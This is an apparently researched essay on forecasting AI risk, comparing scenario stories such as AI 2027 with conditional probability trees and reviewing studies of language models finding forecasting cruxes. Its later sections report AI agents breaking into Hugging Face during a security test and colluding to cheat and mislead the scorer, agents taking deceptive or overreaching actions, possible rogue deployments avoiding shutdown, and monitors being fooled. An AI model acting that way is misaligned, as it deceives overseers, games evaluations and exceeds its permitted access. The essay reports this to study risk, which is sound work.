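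Sets of scenarios are less useful for finding disagreements. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that governments can test their policies against all of them. In June 2026, the British government published its own updated set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, to help policymakers plan. Kokotajlo and Narayanan could both accept that every future in such a set is possible and would still disagree about which are likely.

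### Why an unlikely story can still be useful

Each added step makes a story less likely. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%. *AI 2027* has many more steps than that, and its authors thought some of them unlikely, so the story was almost certain to be wrong somewhere. The same would be true of any story with that much detail, including one in which AI progress stalls.

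Choosing the most likely event at every step wouldn't help, because it would produce an unusually quiet future. Lifland gave the example of a shocking event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any one month, the best guess is that it won't happen. But over 32 months, roughly the time from the story's publication to the arrival of superintelligence in it, the chance of at least one such shock is 62%.

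Saying that one detail is improbable is a weak objection unless the ending would change without it. If the AI systems in the race ending never made a bioweapon, they would still control the economy and both governments. But if China hadn't stolen OpenBrain's model, the company might have had a longer lead and the committee more time to slow down. The theft is therefore a better candidate for a crux than the bioweapon.

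A scenario's low probability matters if someone uses the scenario as a forecast, especially since vivid detail can make an ending seem more likely than it is.

### Turning the dispute into a tree

The dispute can be reduced to four nodes: whether AI automates coding, how quickly superintelligence follows, how quickly businesses adopt AI, and whether people lose control. Members of the AI 2027 team and their later colleagues have published probabilities that roughly fit these nodes. Alexander's come from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Lifland's from the podcast, and Brendan Halstead's from the mid-2026 update. The last column gives illustrative probabilities for Nora, an invented reader who mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor.

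| Node | Published | Nora (illustrative) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2035, a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | 80% (Halstead) | 50% | 1.6 |
| Superintelligence follows within two years | 50% (Lifland) | 5% | 10 |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them | 50% (Alexander) | 20% | 2.5 |
| The first AI systems that people could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity | 20% (Alexander) | 10% | 2 |
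| Product | 4% | 0.05% | 80 |

On a logarithmic scale, the speed-up accounts for just over half of the gap between the two products. Nora's numbers are made up, so we can't learn anything about Narayanan and Kapoor from this result. But if they filled in the last column themselves, the same calculation would show which step to discuss first.

The published column also combines different people's forecasts. Halstead gives his 80% on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Alexander gives adoption 50% without assuming that superintelligence has arrived, and he thinks a superintelligent AI would speed up its own adoption. In a proper tree, one person would give all four numbers, each on the assumption that the earlier events had happened.

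The 4% also covers only the path closest to the story. Lifland puts his 80th percentile for the speed-up at about ten years, so the second node has three branches, with 50% for superintelligence within two years, about 30% for two to ten years, and 20% for later or never. Alexander's 20% for hostile AI applies on every branch once people can no longer stop the AI. If he were certain that AI would eventually reach that point, his overall estimate of the risk from hostile AI would be 20%, five times the product in the table.

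### What the tree shows and what it loses

The two teams' main disputes are easier to sort with a tree. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor that the AI 2027 team rejects. One is that advanced AI will be slow to spread, which belongs at the adoption node. Another is that there are strict "speed limits" on AI progress, which would lower the probability of a fast speed-up.

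The disagreement about speed limits is about what automation would mean. Nora and Lifland could watch the same company replace its programmers and expect very different things to happen next. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that AI improving itself will lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks are outside the lab. But they wrote that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if such self-improvement happens. That makes self-improvement a crux for them, though they haven't published how much it would change their view.

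Anyone who accepts the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI, even without aligning it, should assign a lower probability to a catastrophe if superintelligence arrives. But the tree doesn't record the reason for that probability. Someone who trusts alignment and someone who trusts external controls could both write 10% and still disagree about what governments should pay for.

The remaining three claims fit the tree badly or not at all. Two are about whether to give less weight to speculative or distant risks, which people can disagree about even if they agree on every probability in the table. The third is that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. Someone who thinks it is impossible can write 0%, but no probability expresses the view that it is meaningless.

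The term AGI raises a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of an AI system together with its environment, and think developers would have to build it through experience in the real world. If a tree included the question of whether a laboratory model would pass a certain test by 2035, they might give a high probability and then say that the model wasn't strong AGI. Other readers would think they had changed their minds, when they disagree about whether passing the test amounts to strong AGI.

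The arrival of strong AGI might be the best crux in the dispute, provided both sides accept a definition of it. The joint statement says that if people develop and deploy it within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed. Suppose Nora and a forecaster with Lifland's median date both put the chance of losing control at 20% if strong AGI arrives by 2035 and at 2% if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of arriving by then, and Nora gives it 5%. Apart from the 50%, these numbers are illustrative. Their overall forecasts are 11% and 2.9%, and the whole gap would disappear once they knew whether strong AGI had arrived by 2035. The two sides probably wouldn't agree this closely on the danger, though, and they would have to wait until 2035 to find out.

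Separate milestones can also reveal small differences between people who mostly agree, which would be hard to notice by comparing two stories. In a comment on the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. When they compared numbers, they found that they were close to Lifland on both milestones, expecting automated coding slightly sooner than he did and AI that matches top experts slightly later.

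### Combining scenarios with probabilities

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a large survey that used short scenarios as the branches of a tree. Its participants were economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. They read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated how likely each was. They then forecast the American economy overall and in each scenario. This let the researchers separate disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about its economic effects.

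On average, economists put a 61.4% probability on moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median economist expected economic growth of only 2.5% a year by 2050, or 3.5% in the rapid scenario. The most common reason was that businesses are slow to adopt new technology, which is also one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main arguments. The researchers attributed most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less to different beliefs about the pace of progress.

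If the same is true of AI risk, critics of *AI 2027* spent too much time on its date. But the study was about economic growth and jobs, and its scenarios described only what AI could do, so slow adoption counts as part of AI's effects. A separate node for adoption would show whether experts disagree about how quickly businesses will use AI or about what happens once they do.

None of the experiments described so far directly compared a story with a tree. Mellers and colleagues' training experiment measured only forecasting accuracy, and the adversarial collaboration on AI risk had no group that worked from a story. Researchers could compare the two by pairing people who disagree and giving some pairs a story to mark up and others a tree to fill in. Each person would then predict their partner's answers to new questions. If one format helped people find their real differences, those who used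 it should predict more accurately.

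## Can language models find the cruxes?

Building a tree from expert interviews takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models could take over some of it, and several teams have since tried.

Models already make good forecasts on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on such questions, and puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. So a model could probably give a sensible P(c) for an event in the next few months, but there is less evidence about how well it would estimate P(U|c), and choosing which c to ask about is a separate skill.

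### Writing questions that resolve

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models with web access turn 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 forecasting questions. Other models rejected questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to check, and 1,499 remained after deduplication. An expert forecaster examined 100 of these and found three that nobody could fairly resolve. The researchers estimate that about 4% of the full set has this problem, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus. Models also resolved the questions, and made four mistakes in the 100 that the expert checked.

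A system like this could have saved McCaslin and colleagues' staff a lot of drafting. But it selects questions that are clear and hard to forecast, and a question can be both without revealing anything about AI risk.

In another test, on 500 of the questions, a model wrote three to five subquestions to help forecast each one, then researched and forecast them. With this material, the Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132, on a scale from zero to one. However, the models did the extra research two days later than the original research, so the improvement may have come from more reading or fresher news. Bosse and colleagues left conditional questions for future work.

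### Scoring a question by the price it moves

CruxBench, which Dai and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whether models can choose informative questions. Its ultimate questions are 293 Polymarket markets, all resolved by March 2026. For each market, a model reads up to ten news articles and writes one yes-or-no question that should resolve within a window of at most 30 days. Another model later works out whether and when the question resolved. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the market's average prices in the 24 hours before and after the question resolved. A question that can't be resolved scores zero.

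Value of information (VOI) is an average over both answers to a crux, but the market only reacts to the answer that occurs. For example, forecaster A gave a 0.1% chance to a red flag in which an AI system seizes a country's nuclear weapons. If it happens, A learns 1.65 bits, and if it doesn't, A learns about 0.000002 bits. The VOI is about 0.0017 bits. Scoring the question from what happened would give a number about 1,000 times too high if the seizure occurred, or 750 times too low if it didn't.

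If a model writes 1,000 unrelated questions with these same probabilities, and the probabilities are right, about one of the events will happen and the 1,000 scores will average close to 0.0017 bits. Each score is badly wrong, but the errors cancel in the average. CruxBench can therefore compare models over hundreds of questions, but it can't identify which question was best.

The errors cancel only if prices don't drift in a predictable direction when questions resolve. Dai and colleagues checked this on 2,088 resolutions and found that, at every price level, the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of where it should have been.

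| Who or what chose the moment | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| Random timing | 0.007 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 |

For a market at 50%, a score of 0.016 bits corresponds to a price move of about 7 percentage points, 0.007 bits to about 5 points, and 0.129 bits to about 21. Prices are always moving a little, so even a randomly chosen moment scores above zero. That background movement probably accounts for almost half of Claude Opus 4.6's score. The hindsight figure uses the largest move in each window, which may have surprised everyone, so no question writer could be expected to match that figure.

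Only the top three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons. One reason for the low scores is that 64% of the questions resolved "no" simply because nothing had happened by the deadline, and those resolutions often barely moved the price.

### The Louvre jewels

One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1 generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. On 25 October the authorities announced two arrests, and the market's probability of a return rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and DeepSeek's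 question scored 0.002 bits.

Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the wording of a crux matters as much as its subject. It also shows that their score differs from the VOI that people use when they build a tree. A tree compares a forecaster's belief today with their belief once they know the answer. On 21 October, when the window opened, someone who learned that a suspect would be arrested and charged by mid-November would have gained nearly all the information they could get from Claude's question. CruxBench gives credit only for information that is still new when the question resolves.

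That would be a serious problem for questions about AI. Whether anyone has built an aligned AGI by 2070 will probably become clear gradually, over years, so the price might hardly move on the day the question resolves, even if the answer is important.

A few lucky questions can also affect the rankings. When the Korean pop group NewJeans announced its return in November 2025, a market on whether it would perform again that year jumped. GPT-5.4 and three weaker models had written questions about statements or activities, which the announcement settled, and each scored 0.50 bits. Claude had written a question about whether the group would appeal against a court ruling, and scored 0.05. If Claude had written GPT-5.4's question instead, Claude's average would have risen by 0.0015 bits, about half the difference between the two models' overall scores.

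Even so, the scores seem to measure something useful. When Dai and colleagues gave other models Claude's questions together with the answers, their average Brier score on the markets improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Questions from each of the eight models helped at least a little. The test shows that the answers contained relevant information, though a real forecaster couldn't have known them in advance.

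Scores also correlated strongly with general ability (0.90 across the eight models), so newer models would probably do better. Dai and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, only to check dates. They didn't test the latest models because these may have learned during training how the markets turned out. New markets would solve this problem, but the researchers would have to wait for them to resolve.

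### Do models know what their own forecasts depend on?

A model that forecasts the same event several times will give different reasons each time. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could predict where its forecasts would disagree. The paper defines a crux as a factual question that the forecasts answer differently and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

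The main test used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. There were three scouting reports on each team, and each forecast drew on one report per team, for a total of nine forecasts per game. A model compared all 36 pairs of forecasts and listed the facts on which each pair disagreed, producing about 160 cruxes per game. Separately, the same model read all six reports and predicted the disagreements without seeing any forecasts.

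The researchers drew 25 cruxes from each list and used software to group those that the same evidence would settle. On average, only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists.

Some groups contained a single crux, so they could not include both kinds. To allow for this, Reber and colleagues kept the groups, shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the 50 cruxes, and counted again. With shuffled labels, a group of two contains both kinds 51% of the time and a group of three 77% of the time. The average overlap after shuffling was 39.2%, almost three times the real overlap. The real overlap was lower than the shuffled one in 55 of the 59 games.

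Reber and colleagues describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle. The shuffled figure shows how much the lists would overlap if both came from the same source, so falling below it means that the predicted cruxes tended to resemble one another and the discovered ones did too. The result doesn't show that the model would have done better by guessing, because the researchers didn't test how well a list of random basketball questions would match.

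The discovered cruxes aren't always better for a tree than the predicted ones. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted a disagreement about whether free throws would be decisive. One real disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game, which anyone could look up. Some of the real disagreements may have arisen only because one scouting report included a fact that another left out. The free-throw question is too vague to resolve, but it does concern something that hadn't happened yet.

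On 15 events from Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Each forecast involved its own web searches, while the model that predicted the cruxes saw only the text of the question. For the question of whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the model's predicted cruxes included the company's cash, which was reasonable. The forecasts also took into account the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, which had turned up in the web searches.

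Asking for more specific predictions didn't help much. In the basketball test, the gap between the real and shuffled figures shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the shuffled figure fell, while the overlap itself stayed at about 17%.

Extracting the cruxes from a single forecast written by the model worked better. For basketball, the overlap was 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling, and for the Metaculus events it was slightly higher than the shuffled figure. A single forecast still missed most of the disagreements in the basketball test, where its cruxes matched only 28.6% of the discovered ones.

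The study has two larger weaknesses. Every crux counts equally, so a model that predicted the one important disagreement but missed ten trivial ones would score badly. The matching is also hard to trust. Reber and colleagues checked it against another language model's judgments of 2,000 pairs of cruxes, and no person checked those judgments. That model rated only 34 pairs as equivalent, and only three of those had one crux from each list.

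Most of the models were small. The main basketball test used only GPT-5.4-nano, although the full GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes for Metaculus. Three open-weight models produced a gap in the same direction. The study doesn't show whether the strongest models have the same difficulty.

The procedure might be more useful with people. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote reasons for their forecasts, so a model could compare a skeptic's reasons with a worried expert's and list the facts they disagree about. Participants wouldn't have to predict their own cruxes in an interview, but someone would still need to ask them whether these differences mattered to them.

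### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, did something similar with public conversations. Their study, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They had language models break each guest's argument about AI into premises of five types:

- Factual premises are about the present or past, such as "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely".
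- Forecasts are about what will happen, such as "superintelligence will emerge gradually".
- Causal premises are about what leads to what, such as "good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones".
- Definitional premises are about what a term covers, such as what counts as a relationship.
- Evaluative premises are about what is good or bad, such as "real human interaction is preferable".

The models then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for conflicting premises. They labeled a conflict a *root* if it didn't depend on any other, and a *derivative* if settling another conflict would make it disappear.

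For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks the risk of catastrophe is overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models found seven conflicts between their arguments, three of which were roots. The first was a forecast about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second was a causal question about whether good AI systems could make a failure recoverable. The third was whether people's past success in finding countermeasures is evidence about a risk that allows no second chance.

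The table shows each type's share of the roots in three debates. The numbers in brackets show its share of all premises, which is the share of roots we would expect if every premise were equally likely to cause a conflict.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
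| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

(The 33.4% is a share of all conflicts, including derivative ones. Definitional conflicts make up the small remainder in each debate.)

In the debate on existential risk, causal questions and forecasts account for about two thirds of the roots. The debate on jobs depends even more on forecasts, especially on whether new jobs will replace the old ones, as they have in the past.

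Values seem to matter more in the debate on companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the reductions she had measured, but objected that contact with other people is better. Across this debate, values and definitions each caused more conflicts than their share of premises would suggest, but there were only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and neither difference was statistically significant. Opposed guests contradicted each other in 26% of pairs, compared with 82% in the debate on existential risk.

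People often support arguments with facts that nobody disputes, so we should expect factual premises to make up a smaller share of conflicts than of all premises. The labels are also uncertain. The models classed LeCun and Yampolskiy's third root as factual, but the two could agree on the whole history of countermeasures and still disagree about whether it applies to AI.

Two models, chosen from versions of DeepSeek and Claude, worked on each step, and a third, GPT-4.1, made the final decision. No Claude version was newer than Sonnet 4.6, and Koçak and colleagues say the prompts would need adjusting for other models. On existential risk, the first two models found the same conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they didn't check the conflicts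 or their types, which the main results depend on.

Most of the people compared never spoke to each other, so a short conversation might have cleared up some of the conflicts. Guests also often leave their values unstated, so the models inferred 42.5% of the evaluative premises from the rest of the argument and may have missed others.

Koçak and colleagues answer this last objection by pointing to the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where skeptics and worried experts argued for weeks and moral conflict didn't emerge as the cause of their disagreement. This is weak support, because values weren't among the four explanations the collaboration's researchers considered.

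### Which disagreements a tree can show

Forecasts are the kind of claim that fits a conditional tree best. For example, "Superintelligence will emerge gradually" can become a node once somebody specifies what "gradually" means. Two people can then compare the probability, P(c), that each assigns to it.

Causal disagreements appear in a forecast tree only as different conditional probabilities. Suppose two forecasters, Omar and Priya, both give a 60% chance that an AI system will escape its developers' control by 2050. Omar puts the chance of a catastrophe after an escape at 1%, and Priya puts it at 40%. The tree shows that they disagree about what an escape would lead to, but it doesn't include their reasons.

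We can find out more by adding a node for whether other AI systems contain the escaped one:

| After an escape | Omar | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI systems contain it | 98% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0% | 0% |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 50% | 50% |
| Overall probability of a catastrophe | 1% | 40% |

The causal disagreement has become a disagreement about a forecast, and people could learn something about it from smaller escapes. But this works only if somebody identifies the mechanism and the mechanism produces an observable event. Finding mechanisms may be the most useful thing that models like Koçak and colleagues' could do for a forecast tree. Their catalogue of mechanisms for existential risk contains 38 from optimists and 32 from pessimists, each already written as a sequence of steps.

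Nodes could represent about 66% of the roots on existential risk and 86% of those on jobs if every causal disagreement could be converted this way, or 26% and 48% if none could. Most of the factual disagreements can be checked now, so they don't need a forecast.

A tree doesn't show disagreements about definitions, such as what strong AGI means. Values affect it mainly through the choice of ultimate question. Kuyda and Huberman could agree on every probability in a tree about loneliness and still disagree about whether AI companions are good.

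### Designing a test together

Models can also help opponents look for evidence once they know where they disagree. Mellers and colleagues tried this in a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether the error would be larger for groups that were also minorities in the viewer's community. Language models organised the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined into two studies. The error was larger for such groups, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

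Without a comparison to a collaboration that didn't use AI, we can't tell how much the models contributed. The scientists could also run the deciding experiment themselves, which people arguing about AI risk usually can't do. Omar and Priya could have a model draft a test of whether some AI systems can contain others in a simulation, but they would still have to agree beforehand on how much the result should change their forecasts about a real escape.

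## Do forecasters change their minds when the questions resolve?

Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, but says it would be 30% if a serious accident happened by 2030. The scores for cruxes all rely on A actually moving to 30% if the accident happens. To check this, someone has to wait until the question resolves and ask A again.

Most of the cruxes from the 2022 and 2023 studies resolve in 2030 or later, so a full check isn't possible yet. However, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions have resolved, a newer panel has started to ask its questions again, and recent events are relevant to several cruxes.

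### The tournament's first results

AI progress surprised both groups in the tournament. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to AI reaching that level by that date, and to the results of three tests of language models.

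| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four results probably reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. If so, together they favour the experts' view of AI progress by roughly three to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to one, but that would be right only if the results were independent.

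The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters in climate technology, where this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A group that expects rapid change in every field will do well in the fields where it happens, even if the group can't tell in advance which fields those will be.

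Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. (Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such a rule.)

The institute also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. The test could easily have missed a modest link, because there were so few questions and the tournament's groups differed so little in accuracy. Still, neither side can cite its short-run record as evidence that it is right about extinction.

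The superforecasters could admit that they were wrong about the pace of AI without having to become much more worried. In the small tree made from the tournament's medians, replacing their probability of AGI by 2070 with the experts' raised their risk estimate only from 0.13% to 0.2%. So a superforecaster whose extinction forecast hardly moved after the Olympiad result wasn't necessarily ignoring it.

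More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### A panel that answers the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of monthly surveys. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covered 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The questions cover benefits as well as dangers. For example, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible results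 of rapid progress.

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. It asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. These are the average levels that the Forecasting Research Institute reports:

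| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved in nine months. This doesn't show that they now agree more about the danger, because AI could be as important as electricity without causing a catastrophe. Many individual answers also moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 26% moved by more than one level, 15% up and 11% down.

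Coherent forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to rise, but surprising news can still justify an upward revision. If the panel revised upwards again in both 2027 and 2028, that would suggest its members were reacting too slowly.

Alexander thinks forecasts of AI already show this pattern, though he notes that some experts disagree. As an example of a forecast that was too low, he cites one from summer 2026, when top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. LEAP's experts had given AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve one by 2040. If the chance was the same in each of 15 years, that is about 6% a year, so a solution as early as 2026 would have surprised them too.

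Forecasts of coding ability went out of date even faster. LEAP asked how long a software task the best AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the experts expected by December had appeared before the survey closed.

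Anyone tracking these revisions needs to know what people were forecasting. One early LEAP question asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, not to estimate the probability of an event. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of the answers after criticism, and titotal later explained the error in detail.

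A newer LEAP question, which resembles the accident in forecaster A's tree, is whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. If such an event happens, both groups give a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies chances of roughly 16% and 18% by then. Because the two groups nearly agree, they shouldn't expect the answer to bring their views on catastrophe much closer.

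### Where the earlier cruxes stand

The table compares five questions from the 2022 to 2023 studies with events up to December 2026. The last column gives an interpretation of the written criteria, not an official ruling.

| Question | Deadline | What a "yes" requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous autonomous abilities | 2030 | METR or a similar group concludes that leading models can plan to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Close, but not clearly resolved |
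| Deceptive AI | 2030 | Any one of three things, such as a top lab reporting that a leading model behaved deceptively | Very probably yes |
| Purchases by AI | 2030 | Any one of three things, such as a million users for AI products designed to make complex purchases | Open to dispute |
| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | Revenue at least doubles over each two-year period from 2023 | Open |
| AI helping to develop AI | 2026 | Two of three signs, including three commercial apps written solely by AI | Likely to end in dispute |

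The first question was the best convergent crux in the adversarial collaboration. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start at least a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment is close to what the question describes, but it wouldn't meet the criteria if staff could easily shut it down. People could also disagree about how hard avoiding shutdown has to be, since restarting copies of a program when somebody turns one off is much easier than breaking into secured computing clusters.

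The evidence on deception is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together to cheat on the test and mislead its scoring system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself and Anthropic reported similar incidents.

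The criteria accept wording equivalent to "deceptive", and cheating on a test while misleading the scorer is hard to describe any other way. Someone could still object that METR is neither a lab nor a regulator, and that the labs' own reports have to describe the behaviour as deceptive.

The expert who suggested this question imagined an AI acting deceptively "at deployment". The question as written also counts systems that a company is only testing, so it can resolve yes without the event the expert had in mind. A worried expert might also have expected deception to come with an attempt to gain power. METR reported in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, but that it knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

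The break-in also bears on one of the highest-scoring questions in McCaslin and colleagues' study, whether developers will have to disable a costly AI system by 2050 after it seeks power. The question's examples of power-seeking include hacking. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and stopping a test isn't obviously the same as disabling an AI. On average, the superforecasters said a yes would multiply their estimate of the risk by 2.4, but they were probably imagining something more alarming than this break-in.

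Companies already sell AI agents that can shop for their users, so how the purchasing question resolves may depend on what those agents were designed to do. The question covers products "designed to autonomously make complex, novel purchasing decisions", and a general assistant that orders groceries may not count. It would be a good test of whether forecasters update as they said they would, because the superforecasters ranked it 20th of 23 questions, while the experts ranked it second of the seven 2030 questions they saw. If it resolves yes, the experts should change their forecasts more than the superforecasters do.

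The revenue question can't resolve yes before 2030, because every two-year period has to meet the standard. Growth that just met this standard would multiply revenue about 11-fold in seven years. Figures from any one of four named market research firms are enough for a yes, so the answer may depend on the firm with the broadest definition of deep learning.

The last question in the table has the opposite problem to the one about deception, because it could resolve no even if the expert's idea came true. AI systems plainly help to develop other AI systems now, and commercial apps written solely by AI almost certainly exist. But a second sign, three review articles written solely by AI in well-ranked journals, would be hard to verify, and the third depends on a survey of mechanical engineers that may never take place.

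A newer LEAP question has already had a near miss of this kind. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released, but forecasters could still learn almost as much from it as from one that counted.

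### Keeping a forecast without contradicting yourself

If a crux resolves yes and someone's forecast doesn't move, they may not have updated as they said they would, or they may have seen the event coming. For example, forecaster A gave the accident a 50% chance, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe if it happened and 10% if it didn't. By 2029 the warning signs might be so clear that A gives the accident a 95% chance. A's forecast of a catastrophe would then be 95% × 30% + 5% × 10% = 29%, and the accident would raise it by only one percentage point, to 30%.

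Someone who compared A's answers just before and just after the accident would see almost no change, because A would already have made nearly all of the promised move from the original 20%. An organiser can detect this earlier movement only by regularly asking for the probability of the crux along with the forecast for the ultimate question. The median skeptic gave only a 1% chance that evaluators would find dangerous autonomous abilities by 2030. If METR's recent work has raised that probability, skeptics should already have made part of any promised update.

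Other news can also cancel the effect of an event. The same METR report that described deceptive agents found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although people or AI systems could disable or fool the monitors. A reader might be no more worried after reading both findings than before. The accident multiplies A's odds of a catastrophe by about 1.7. If A also learned about a monitoring method whose success was 1.7 times as likely in worlds without a catastrophe as in worlds with one, A would return to 20%.

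To check that A had taken the accident into account, an organiser could ask what A would forecast without the accident. Good news about monitoring should lower the 10% on that branch to about 6%. An answer of 6% would mean the accident made a difference, while 20% would mean it made none. A could still invent the offsetting news as an excuse, so A's explanation is more believable if A had said beforehand that monitoring would matter.

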